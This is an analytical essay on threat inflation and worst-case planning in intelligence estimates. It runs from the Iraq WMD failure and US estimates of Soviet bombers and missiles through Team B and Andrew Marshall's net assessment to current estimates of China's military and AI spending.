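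In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. They also reported that Iraq had biological weapons, mobile plants for making more, and probably up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003. Its investigators then found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart the nuclear program after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile plants, and no substantial chemical stockpiles. Almost the agencies' only correct finding was that Iraq had deployed missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit. The commission that reviewed the intelligence told the president, in a letter quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments on these weapons.

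The commission considered it reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, hidden programs from inspectors and failed to account for old stocks, but it blamed analysts for turning that hypothesis into a presumption. They came to demand evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and some interpreted contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. For instance, most agencies thought the high-strength aluminum tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that analysts may have made a similar mistake about the chemical and biological stocks by assuming that anything Iraq could not absolutely prove it had destroyed still existed and still worked.

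The planner who prepares for 138 starts with an honest estimate of 100 and adds a margin, whereas the analysts on Iraq raised the estimate itself. Some of them also treated contrary evidence as confirmation, so better information could not have lowered their estimate the way it lowered the planner's figure from 138 to 113.

Officials then used the estimate to make the insurance argument again, this time with an invasion as the precaution. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell asked the UN Security Council whether it should risk Saddam Hussein someday using such weapons, and answered that the United States "will not and cannot run that risk".

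The formula gives a different answer when overestimating does that much harm. For a yes-or-no decision, a government should act if the probability of the threat is above Co/(Cu + Co), where Co is now the harm from acting needlessly and Cu is the harm from failing to act against a real threat. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of Iraqi chemical stockpiles was 30 percent. If leaving troops without protective suits they needed would do nine times as much harm as issuing suits they didn't need, the threshold is 10 percent and the army should issue them. If a needless invasion would do as much harm as leaving real stockpiles in place, the threshold for invading is 50 percent, so the government should not invade on the same estimate.

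The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* reached much the same conclusion. It called worst-case planning "valid and vital" but acting on worst-case assumptions "neither safe nor wise". It also argued that war and inaction were not the only options, because UN inspections could have continued and would have supplied the information that the estimate lacked. A year into the war, Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) described harms that included the fight against a continuing resistance, damage to America's reputation and growing support for Islamist views like those of al-Qaeda.

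### When caution becomes threat inflation

Kaufmann blamed officials more than analysts. In his account, the administration already knew what policy it wanted, chose intelligence for its political usefulness, and passed over the October 2002 estimate's judgment that Saddam was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the estimate, while the Carnegie Endowment thought the assessments had changed so sharply in 2002 that policymakers had probably begun to influence them unduly. The dispute over White House pressure continued for years, as FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) shows. Kaufmann and the commission disagree less than they seem to, because they examined different questions. The commission asked whether analysts had bent their judgments, and relied heavily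 on the analysts' own word that they hadn't, while Kaufmann was more concerned with what officials did with those judgments afterwards.

He also offered a way to tell threat inflation from ordinary caution. A claim counts as inflation if it meets any of these tests:

- it goes beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible;
- it belongs to a consistent pattern of worst-case claims about facts that have little to do with each other;
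- it depends on a double standard that favors alarming evidence;
- it is circular, as when officials cited Saddam's hostility as evidence of weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

By these tests, a planner who prepares for 138 and says that his estimate is 100 isn't inflating the threat. An official who tells the public that the rival has 250 is inflating it, because that figure lies five standard deviations above the estimate. The second test is harder to apply to military plans, because a careful planner, like an alarmist, would lean toward the worst case on unrelated questions about tanks, missiles and submarines. An outsider can tell the two apart only if the planner records his estimate and his margin separately.

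The literature offers several explanations of why threat inflation succeeds. A volume edited by Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer contrasts realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism (the view that shared ideas shape what people regard as a threat). Lawrence Freedman, in *War in Iraq* (2004), wrote of a "long tradition of overstatement" when leaders want the public to accept sacrifices, and gave an example from 1947. In *Selling the Market Short* (2005), an exchange of letters with Kaufmann, Ronald Krebs disputed Kaufmann's account of the Iraq debate.

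The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* gives the explanation that best fits the formula. It argues that the benefits of an expansive foreign policy go to a few organized groups, while the costs are spread across the whole country. A navy that gets more ships from a high estimate doesn't pay for them. An analyst may lose his career for failing to predict an attack but will rarely suffer for a surplus of missiles. Both lose less from overestimating than the nation does, so even if they follow the rule correctly, their figure will be too high.

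### What the disasters of underestimation prove

Defenders of worst-case planning can point to countries that suffered heavy losses after underestimating an enemy. E-International Relations describes the failure to foresee Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as the event that led to the modern American intelligence community. *Strategic Blindness*, a polemical essay on the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, argues that Israeli leaders did nothing because they couldn't believe Hamas would act on its plans. Such losses come within hours and nobody can reverse them, whereas a government that has bought too many ships can at least buy fewer the next year.

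But the Americans were wrong chiefly about where and when Japan would strike, and on the essay's account, the Israelis were wrong about whether Hamas meant what it had written. Neither disaster came mainly from undercounting the enemy's forces, so although both cases strongly support the capabilities doctrine, they offer much less support for inflating the number of ships or fighters in an estimate.

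Iraq before 1991 is a better example of a rival whose program was further along than analysts thought, but analysts then overcorrected and overestimated it. American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were too low in the early 1970s and too high by the end of the decade, and Garthoff suspected a similar overcorrection.

The historical record can't establish how much worse it is to underestimate a rival than to overestimate one. A surprise attack leads to an inquiry and decades of books, while an unneeded army division attracts little notice. The overestimate of Iraq's weapons received so much attention only because it led to a war. This uneven attention makes underestimates look relatively more common and more harmful than they are. The record is also biased in the other direction, because attacks that strong defenses prevented leave no trace, and the defenses get no credit for preventing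 them.

The case for erring toward overestimation is most convincing for preparations that a rival has little reason to fear, such as dispersing aircraft, building shelters or repairing flaws in one's own software. If the estimate proves too high, these preparations waste money but give the rival little cause to arm. A new long-range missile may cost the same and rest on the same estimate, but it also gives the rival a threat to prepare for.

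## How American estimates of Soviet forces went wrong in both directions

Planners can rarely find out whether their margin of safety was the right size. American estimates of Soviet forces are an exception, because the United States has declassified hundreds of them and later evidence shows what the Soviet Union had. The CIA coordinated the most important ones, the National Intelligence Estimates, which gave the joint judgment of the civilian and military intelligence agencies. An agency could dissent in a footnote, so readers can see which agencies leaned toward the worst case and why.

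### The bomber gap

Between 1955 and 1957, American intelligence agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, the kind that could reach the United States. The Soviet Union never fielded more than about 150, plus 50 fitted out as aerial refueling tankers. The projections led to a public outcry over a "bomber gap" in the Soviets' favor.

Garthoff blames poor information about Soviet aviation and mistaken assumptions about Soviet "requirements", meaning the forces that American analysts thought Soviet commanders must want. Soviet medium bombers had little ability to attack the United States without refueling, so in 1954 analysts expected the Soviet air force to have 850 tankers by 1959, although it had no experience of refueling in flight. It acquired about 70. The medium bombers were mainly for targets in Europe and Asia, which mattered more to Moscow than the Americans assumed.

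The CIA at first accepted the US Air Force's projections. It then studied Soviet aircraft factories, partly with photographs from U-2 spy planes, and by 1958 its findings had undermined the claim of a bomber gap.

### The missile gap

In their first estimates, from October 1954 to March 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December the agencies issued a special estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They now expected the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959 and up to 500 by about mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four in 1961.

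American analysts had little evidence. They knew of four launches from the new Soviet test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. They weren't sure whether the other two were missile tests or preparations for the satellite launches, and the Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought that flight tests of the missile itself had not begun.

The agencies defined a "substantial" Soviet capability as 500 missiles and openly called the definition arbitrary. Nobody had counted that many missiles or seen a plan to build them. The agencies judged that Soviet factories, construction crews and training units could probably reach that number two or at most three years after the first ten missiles were ready. This estimate of capability became a forecast because the agencies also believed that Soviet leaders wanted a large force as quickly as possible. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National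 Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), analysts predicted Soviet missile production by extrapolating from the capacity of American industry.

Forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1961 fell as the date approached. In 1960 the CIA expected 150 missiles, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). By June 1961 the agencies were estimating the current force, but they still disagreed widely. The table compares their estimates in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) with Garthoff's figures for the actual force.

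| Agency | ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy intelligence | "a few" | 150–300 |
| CIA and the remaining agencies | 50–100 | 200–400 |
| State Department | 75–125 | no single figure |
| Air Force intelligence | at least 120 | 850 |
| Real number | 4 | 209 |

### Why Army and Navy intelligence came closer

The agencies had not positively identified a single launch site away from the test range, and they disagreed about what this meant. Army and Navy intelligence concluded that few launchers existed, if any. The missile weighed up to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, and depended on railways, so they reasoned that building launchers for it would be a large project that American intelligence ought to notice. They also noted that in other Soviet missile programs, a trial launch site had appeared at the test range before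 the first operational site or along with it, and the trial site for the ICBM had not appeared until 1960.

Air Force intelligence attributed the lack of confirmed sites to Soviet secrecy and gaps in American coverage. It claimed to have reasonably good evidence of 10 to 15 launch complexes and was studying about 20 more suspect areas. It added that if some of these proved to be mistakes, analysts would undoubtedly find others to replace them, a claim that no search could have disproved. The Air Force also argued that Soviet leaders were determined to dominate the world and therefore needed clear military superiority. The highest figure in the estimate thus depended partly on a judgment about Soviet aims, which the capabilities doctrine was supposed to keep out of such counts.

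A failed search is stronger evidence against a large force than against a small one. Suppose American intelligence had a one-in-five chance of finding any given launch complex. It would have about an 11 percent chance of missing all of them if there were ten, but only about a 1 percent chance if there were twenty. The Air Force was right that the search was incomplete, but the more launchers it claimed, the less likely it was that the search would have missed them all.

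The services also had money at stake. The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for buying more. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget and had reason to prefer a low count. Garthoff, who had worked on the CIA's estimates, considers the CIA the agency least influenced by institutional interest. But service rivalry can't explain every estimate in the table, since the State Department bought no missiles and still gave a higher estimate than the CIA. The Army and Navy's interest in a low count also doesn't weaken their argument about the missile's size.

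A dispute over Soviet manpower shows more clearly how the services inflated their figures. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate. The CIA's director ordered a new study. Each American service counted the men in its Soviet counterpart, and the combined total was even higher than before. CIA analysts then pressed the services to justify their claims in detail, and in many cases they couldn't. The agencies eventually accepted Khrushchev's figure as substantially correct. The overestimate was partly the result of neglecting manpower, because the Air Force had concentrated on counting aircraft and the Navy on counting ships.

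### How satellite photographs ended the dispute

New intelligence, above all satellite photographs, largely settled the missile question during 1961. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to hold ICBMs, and they knew from the test range what a launch site looked like. Many of the suspect areas were empty. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes had not been suspected before, so the Air Force had been right that the earlier search was missing sites. The Air Force's new estimate was about 50 launchers.

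The agencies concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one. American analysts in 1957 may have been right about how fast the Soviet Union could build missiles, but they had given too little weight to the possibility that its leaders would choose to wait.

During the same period, the agencies underestimated the weapons that threatened America's allies. In early 1960 they estimated that the Soviet Union would need 250 launchers for its medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe and Asia. The force eventually reached 709. They had also expected the number of medium jet bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice that many. Garthoff traces both mistakes to the American habit of treating any force not aimed at the United States as "peripheral".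 Soviet leaders, with NATO's nuclear forces close to their borders, did not see these weapons that way. The analysts were therefore cautious only about the danger that already worried them, an attack on their own country.

### The forecasts that ran low

After 1961 the agencies could count existing launchers well, but their longer-term forecasts began to come out too low. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American officials had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. If he was right, exaggerated forecasts could not have driven the American buildup of those years. He also objected to the term "arms race", which he thought misled as much as it informed, according to Gray's *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982).

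Wohlstetter wrote before the secret estimates became public. They support him on ICBMs, as Garthoff's figures show:

| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Real number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

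Even the Air Force, in its dissent of 1964, predicted only 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970.

The agencies again guessed how many missiles the Soviets thought they needed, but this time they guessed too low. They assumed that Soviet leaders would stop building missiles once they had enough to deter an attack. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), they saw no sign that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* explains that analysts did not recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. The leaders who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 abandoned his attempt to hold down military spending.

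Garthoff finds the mistake hard to understand, because the United States also wanted its missiles mainly for deterrence and had chosen to build more than 1,000 of them. Analysts had gone wrong by assuming that the Soviets would copy American tankers and factories, but they would have estimated missile numbers better by assuming that the Soviets would match the American total.

According to the CIA's history, the underestimates were about as large, in launchers, as the earlier overestimates, but much smaller as a share of the Soviet force. For example, the 1957 forecast of 500 launchers was 496 too high and 125 times the real number. The top of the 1964 forecast was 671 too low and about half the real number.

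A writer in The New York Review of Books answered Wohlstetter that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the estimated worst case, and that pessimistic officials had treated worst-case predictions as probable. The first claim is wrong for ICBMs in these years, because the real force exceeded the top of the estimated range in every row of the table. It is more convincing for other weapons. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers, but only the system around Moscow existed when a treaty stopped further deployment.

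Counting launchers also leaves out the warheads the United States was adding. It stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967 because putting several warheads on each missile was a cheaper way to achieve superiority. In 1980 it still had about 9,200 strategic warheads and bombs, compared with the Soviet Union's 6,000. Wohlstetter was right that the forecasts had failed, but their failure didn't leave the United States with the weaker force.

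### The Team B exercise

The low forecasts made many people in Washington more anxious about the forces the Soviets had since built. Several members of the president's foreign intelligence advisory board thought the official estimates were complacent. They proposed that outsiders with a more skeptical view of Soviet aims write a competing estimate from the same secret data. William Colby, the director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. One panel studied missile accuracy and another studied air defenses. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B."

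The *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) argued that official analysts relied too much on "hard" data from satellites and other technical means and neglected Soviet strategic thought. It accused them of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders would behave like Americans in the same position. In Team B's view, because Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, analysts assumed Soviet leaders did too. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in every branch of their forces. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

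The panel chose to concentrate on what the Soviets were striving for and did not assess their chances of success. In doing so, it departed further from the capabilities doctrine than the Air Force had in 1961. It made a worst-case assessment of Soviet intentions and also tended to expect the worst about Soviet weapons.

Most of those expectations were wrong. Team B predicted 500 Backfire medium bombers by 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It overestimated the range of the Backfire and the accuracy of the newest Soviet ICBMs, and it expected a mobile missile defense that the Soviet Union never fielded. When American intelligence found no sign of a Soviet method for detecting submarines without using sound, Team B considered the lack of evidence ominous, a mistake some analysts later repeated with Iraq. Team B also saw no sign that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces,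 but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. In 1982 CIA analysts found that this spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown.

Some of the panel's criticism was better founded. Official forecasts in the 1960s had been too low, and Garthoff himself saw the neglect of Soviet forces facing Europe as an example of mirror-imaging. The Soviet civil defense program was also larger than analysts had believed, although the CIA had begun to re-examine it before Team B did. But the panel wrongly treated the program as part of a plan to win a nuclear war. By the CIA's later calculations, such a war would immediately kill about 15 million Soviet citizens even if the government had evacuated the cities and filled the shelters, and about 85 million if it had done little to prepare.

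The official analysts then overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, as Team B had, but they did so because Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than they had expected. In 1978 they judged that a surprise attack could threaten America's Minuteman ICBMs in their silos by 1980 or 1981. After correcting the accuracy figures, they moved the date to the early 1990s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, concluded that this much-discussed period of American weakness had never existed.

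An admiring introduction to a reprint of the Team B report credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff found only a small direct effect, mostly more cautious wording about Soviet aims. He thinks it is clear in retrospect that Soviet leaders never believed they had the means to win a nuclear war, though he concedes the evidence can't fully settle the matter.

### Whether worst-case assessment corrected the errors

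From 1974 to 1986, every annual estimate overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. Of 17 new or modernized weapons, the agencies expected 10 too early and one too late. Between 1978 and 1985, even the low end of their forecasts for Soviet warheads was above the real number. In 1986 the CIA's own Soviet specialists tried to dissent from the forecasts. MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* reports that they thought the projected forces would cost too much to fit Gorbachev's plans for reviving the economy.

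A fixed safety margin would have done little to correct errors that ran in both directions. Adding the 38 percent from the earlier insurance example to the middle of the 1964 forecast gives about 760 launchers, far below the actual 1,371. Adding it to the top of the June 1961 estimate raises 100 launchers to 138, when the Soviets had four. Both errors came from misjudging what Soviet leaders had decided to build. Using the most pessimistic agency's estimates would not have helped either, because the Air Force was far too high in 1961 and too low in 1964.

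Better observation reduced the errors, as it had with the bomber and missile gaps. Launch sites took about 18 to 24 months to build, so analysts who saw construction under way could estimate the force a year or two ahead with some confidence. Further ahead, they again had to guess at Soviet plans, and their accuracy fell sharply.

In the June 1961 dissent, the State Department's intelligence chief proposed that the agencies print two figures, the probable Soviet force and the largest one the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers. This could have kept the worst case from distorting the main estimate, because policymakers would have known which figure was the forecast and which was the precaution. Both of his figures were far too high, but new photographs could have lowered them. Even accurate counts would not have shown how the missiles would fare against American forces. Andrew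 Marshall's office at the Pentagon later took on that comparison.

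## Net assessment as an alternative to counting forces

Before Andrew Marshall took over the Pentagon's new Office of Net Assessment in 1973, he worked at RAND, a research organization that did much of its work for the US Air Force. There he came to doubt that policymakers could learn what they needed to know from even an accurate count of Soviet weapons. Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, called such counts "an evasion of the problem" because they leave out how one country's forces would fare against another's. In the CIA's terms from the 1950s, most estimates covered only gross capabilities, and he wanted estimates of net capabilities.

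### What Marshall objected to in force counts

One of Marshall's examples was the yearly survey by London's Institute for Strategic Studies. It listed each country's population, defense budget, divisions, ships and bombers and left readers to judge the balance. Marshall thought the survey very useful as a description. But readers tend to assume that equal forces mean equal power, although in 1940 Germany quickly defeated French and British forces about equal to its own.

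He doubted that military power even ranks countries in a consistent order. Country A's submarines might defeat B's surface fleet, and B's fleet might defeat C's patrol ships, but C's patrol ships might hunt submarines well enough to defeat A's. Adding up an alliance's forces is also misleading, since allies differ in training and may want different things from the same war.

Marshall was most interested in the judgments implied by planners' purchases. When an opponent bought bombers, American planners tended to buy more bombers, although better air defenses might have been more useful. He called this the "symmetry syndrome" and admitted he was exaggerating a tendency. Copying the rival spared planners the uncertain work of calculating how a battle would go and let them concentrate on peacetime worries such as shrinking budgets and officers' careers. He credited McNamara's Pentagon with breaking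 the habit by comparing how different forces would perform in particular conflicts.

At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and bombers, while the Soviets insisted that no attack could begin until ground forces had mobilized. Marshall thought the West could have offered to let the Soviets monitor its ground forces in Europe in exchange for monitoring Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed this, because negotiators assumed that both sides should accept the same arrangements.

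In 1972 Marshall turned these objections into advice in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, which stayed classified until 2010. The summary, translated into German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), starts from the fact that the United States was already in a long arms race. It concludes that the country should work out what kind of contest this was, clarify its goals and learn to compete well.

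### The steps of a net assessment

An analyst first chooses a competition narrow enough to study. "The United States against the Soviet Union" is too broad, but "NATO against the Warsaw Pact in a war over Germany" is manageable. The analyst must also decide how the war might start and which versions of it matter most. These choices can determine the result of the assessment, because a force that does well in one war may do badly in another.

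The next step is to compare what both sides could bring to that fight. Marshall described maps of Asia with lines showing how far forward the United States and China could each supply a given number of units. The two countries' lines met well inside the continent, even near India's difficult northern border, where many people assumed China had the advantage. Counting soldiers would not have revealed this. But Marshall pointed out that such comparisons usually assume both sides fight equally well, which has rarely been true in real wars.

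Then the analyst studies how the rival's organizations behave. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed from 1945 to the early 1960s, and concluded that the accepted explanations were substantially wrong. Most analysts assumed that Soviet leaders adopted a doctrine and then bought the forces it required. But the biggest changes, including the atomic and missile programs, began under Stalin, when military journals were stagnant, and the forces hardly changed in the mid-1950s, when the journals were full of debate. Marshall preferred to treat the Soviet military as a large bureaucracy whose parts competed for money. For example, a tank marshal who argued against spending more on rockets was probably speaking for the tank forces.

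RAND's planning games showed what analysts missed by ignoring bureaucracy. Players who designed forces for either side scrapped old weapons quickly and spent much more on new ones than real governments did, which made the results too efficient to be believable.

The analyst searches this history for lasting asymmetries, which are differences between the two sides likely to survive a change of leader or budget. According to Balzer (2024), Loftus and Marshall found that the German invasion had left the Soviets inclined to spend heavily on air defense and regional nuclear forces. The Soviet ground forces, which first controlled the missiles, had little interest in intercontinental attack. That helps explain why American analysts had so badly underestimated the number of Soviet missiles that could hit Europe and Asia.

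Finally, the analyst states what remains uncertain. Marshall thought that a rival's forces were fairly predictable for four or five years, because most of each year's budget goes to programs already under way. Forecasting further ahead, he said, required an understanding of military bureaucracies that nobody had. The office he founded later looked 20 to 30 years ahead. It could reasonably study slow trends and possible surprises over such a period, but by his own argument it could not confidently predict a rival's forces.

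### Competitive strategies and the Soviet air defenses

Marshall also wanted to use the asymmetries. In a competitive strategy, a country chooses its own programs partly to draw a rival into expensive responses, ideally ones that leave the rival with weapons less dangerous to the first country. The idea came partly from business. Shishko's *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (1979) compared the Defense Department to a firm that must decide what to produce as well as how to produce it cheaply. Weinberger made competitive strategies an official Pentagon initiative in 1986.

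The standard example is the American bomber. The Soviet Union had a very long border to protect and, as Balzer notes, a separate air defense service with a leading position in its military. As long as American bombers could get through, Soviet planners had reason to keep buying radars, interceptor aircraft and surface-to-air missiles. The United States reduced the value of older defenses by adopting low-altitude flight and later cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. The money the Soviets spent on air defense was no longer available for missiles that could hit American cities. A planner who sized the American bomber force to match the Soviet one might have cut it, because the Soviets had so few heavy bombers.

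The Soviet Union did spend enormous sums on air defense. It is much harder to say how much of that spending American strategy caused. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion a year on bombers and the Soviet Union spends $30 billion on defending against them. This looks like a three-to-one bargain. But only the spending that the bombers added should count:

| What the Soviets would have spent without the bombers | Spending the bombers caused | Soviet cost per American dollar |
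|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 billion | $2.50 |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $1.00 |
| $27 billion | $3 billion | $0.30 |

The program in the last row would have failed if its only purpose was to impose costs. It might still have been worthwhile if the United States needed the bombers anyway to deter an attack, or if the Soviet economy was so much smaller that $3 billion hurt it more than $10 billion hurt the American one.

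The Soviet Union would probably have spent heavily on air defense even against a much smaller American bomber force. It had suffered a devastating invasion and had a powerful air defense service, and Marshall dated its emphasis on air defense to Stalin's time, two decades before he recommended competing in this way. That existing emphasis made the strategy promising, but it also makes it hard to prove that the strategy caused the spending. American bombers also had other purposes, and the US Air Force would have wanted them without any theory of competition. Soviet weapons spending grew slowly after 1976, which does not suggest a sudden surge, although money could have moved within the budget.

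A competitive strategy partly addresses the danger of arms races. If a rival will react anyway, it is better to provoke it into buying interceptors than missiles. But the American bombers meant to provoke that reaction could also attack Soviet cities, and a Soviet planner judging by capabilities could not know that the Americans valued them partly because defending against them would drain the Soviet budget.

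### The Office of Net Assessment and its critics

Marshall ran the office from 1973 until he retired in January 2015, at 93. In CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of the office, describes a staff of about a dozen with a research budget of roughly $20 million. They sent their findings directly to the Pentagon's leaders so that the bureaucracy couldn't water them down. Krepinevich credits them with identifying China in the 1990s as a future challenger, when most of Washington expected it to become a responsible partner.

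In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, Yang (2025) adds that the office exposed Soviet vulnerabilities and contributed to several later American plans for fighting a technologically advanced enemy, but he acknowledges that its specific projects remain classified. Outsiders can find predictions that came true but can't count the ones that didn't, so the office's success rate is unknown. According to a New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), some studies had only one or two readers. Such a small readership may have protected candid advice, but it also shielded weak work from criticism.

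Some critics doubted that the office was doing its job. Lawrence (2025), in *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment*, complained that under Marshall the office produced a great deal of analysis but no net assessments. Lawrence had done research for Marshall, including a 2004 study that gave little support to the idea of a technological revolution in warfare. Marshall had championed that idea, so he was at least willing to fund research that could contradict him. Senator Chuck Grassley questioned the value of studies that included a workshop on "Americans as a Warlike People" and an analysis of Vladimir Putin's body movements. In 2020 he proposed cutting the office's budget to $10 million a year.

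Others thought the office encouraged the worst-case planning that net assessment was supposed to restrain. Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Washington Post in 2012 about an old joke that it should be called the Office of Threat Inflation. He objected that the office went beyond exploring worst cases and persuaded others to act as though those cases were inevitable. China's later buildup makes the office's early warnings look more accurate, but it doesn't fully answer Posen's objection, because an analyst can be right that a rival will grow stronger and still exaggerate how fast, or recommend a response that makes the rivalry worse.

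On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reported that his memo reassigned the staff, ended the research contracts, and gave his deputy 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office around Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon publicly cited efficiency. Yang also suspected politics, because the next day a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", President Trump's term for the investigation of his 2016 campaign. The Washington Post reported on October 24, 2025, that Hegseth had restored the office with a lower status and a smaller budget.

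### China's spending on military equipment

In December 2026, the Long Term Strategy Group, a private consultancy, supplied the kind of number that Marshall distrusted. It estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). China had taken the lead in 2022, by about $3 billion. The group warned that if current trends continued, American forces would face an opponent "better armed in both quantitative and qualitative terms", according to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*.

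The lead is about 4 percent, and it depends on how the analysts priced Chinese weapons. Jackie Deal, the group's founder, explained in *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) that they had estimated what comparable systems would cost the United States. This avoids treating a cheap Chinese ship as a small one. But it tends to make the rival's purchases look expensive, because countries buy more of what they can produce cheaply. In an invented case, suppose that a ship costs 3 units in the United States and 1 in China, while a squadron of aircraft costs 1 unit in the United States and 2 in China:

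| Purchases in one year | Cost at American prices | Cost at Chinese prices |
|---|---|---|
| China: 10 ships, 2 squadrons | 32 | 14 |
| United States: 4 ships, 15 squadrons | 27 | 34 |

China is 4 percent ahead when ships and aircraft are valued at American prices, but far behind when the same ships and aircraft are valued at Chinese prices. Neither set of prices is wrong, and the lead is small enough that the choice between them can reverse it.

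Estimates of China's total military spending vary even more. *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* (Bertuca, 2024) gives the Pentagon's range for a year in which Beijing announced $220 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute adjusted for Chinese wages and prices and reached $711 billion for 2022, according to The Bulwark's *China’s Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*. When Trump urged Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for the American military, he put the Chinese figure at over $4 trillion including subsidies. That is more than five times Eaglen's estimate, and it fails Kaufmann's first test for threat inflation.

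In 2022, before this study, Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, called threat inflation "a major problem" in assessments of China's military. The group's finding that China is buying a great deal of modern equipment is plausible, and China's fleet and missile force are plainly visible. But it is doubtful that one year's purchases show who is better armed.

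A net assessment would start with a specific conflict, most likely one over Taiwan. It would then count the equipment each side already owns, since China's estimated lead in equipment spending for 2022 to 2024 totals about $12 billion to $15 billion, roughly the price of one new American aircraft carrier. It would also examine what the rest of each budget buys. The Pentagon spends a larger share than China on operations and maintenance, which can mean an aging force that is costly to run, but can also mean better-trained crews and more aircraft ready to fly.

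Some of these additions would make the United States look weaker. Its military spending in 2025 was almost three times China's, but it has commitments around the world, while China could concentrate its forces near its own coast. The Department of War estimates that PLA strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, which would threaten many of the bases and ports that American forces would need. Japan and Australia might help, but an analyst would have to judge whether they would fight before adding their ships to the American total. An assessment in Marshall's style would also look for Chinese weaknesses that American programs could exploit, which don't show up in a comparison of budgets.

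### How widely AI spreads

Estimates of Chinese AI also often count money. The same news report cites a Stanford estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023 and a 2020 CSET estimate that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Neither figure shows how many Chinese units use AI or whether they fight better with it.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that observers also pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country's long-term power depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy than on dominating a new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemistry and other advanced sciences, but the United States was better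 at training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. These engineers spread machine tools and new production methods across many industries, and American productivity pulled ahead. Ding considers China much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so estimates based on its best laboratories are likely to overrate it.

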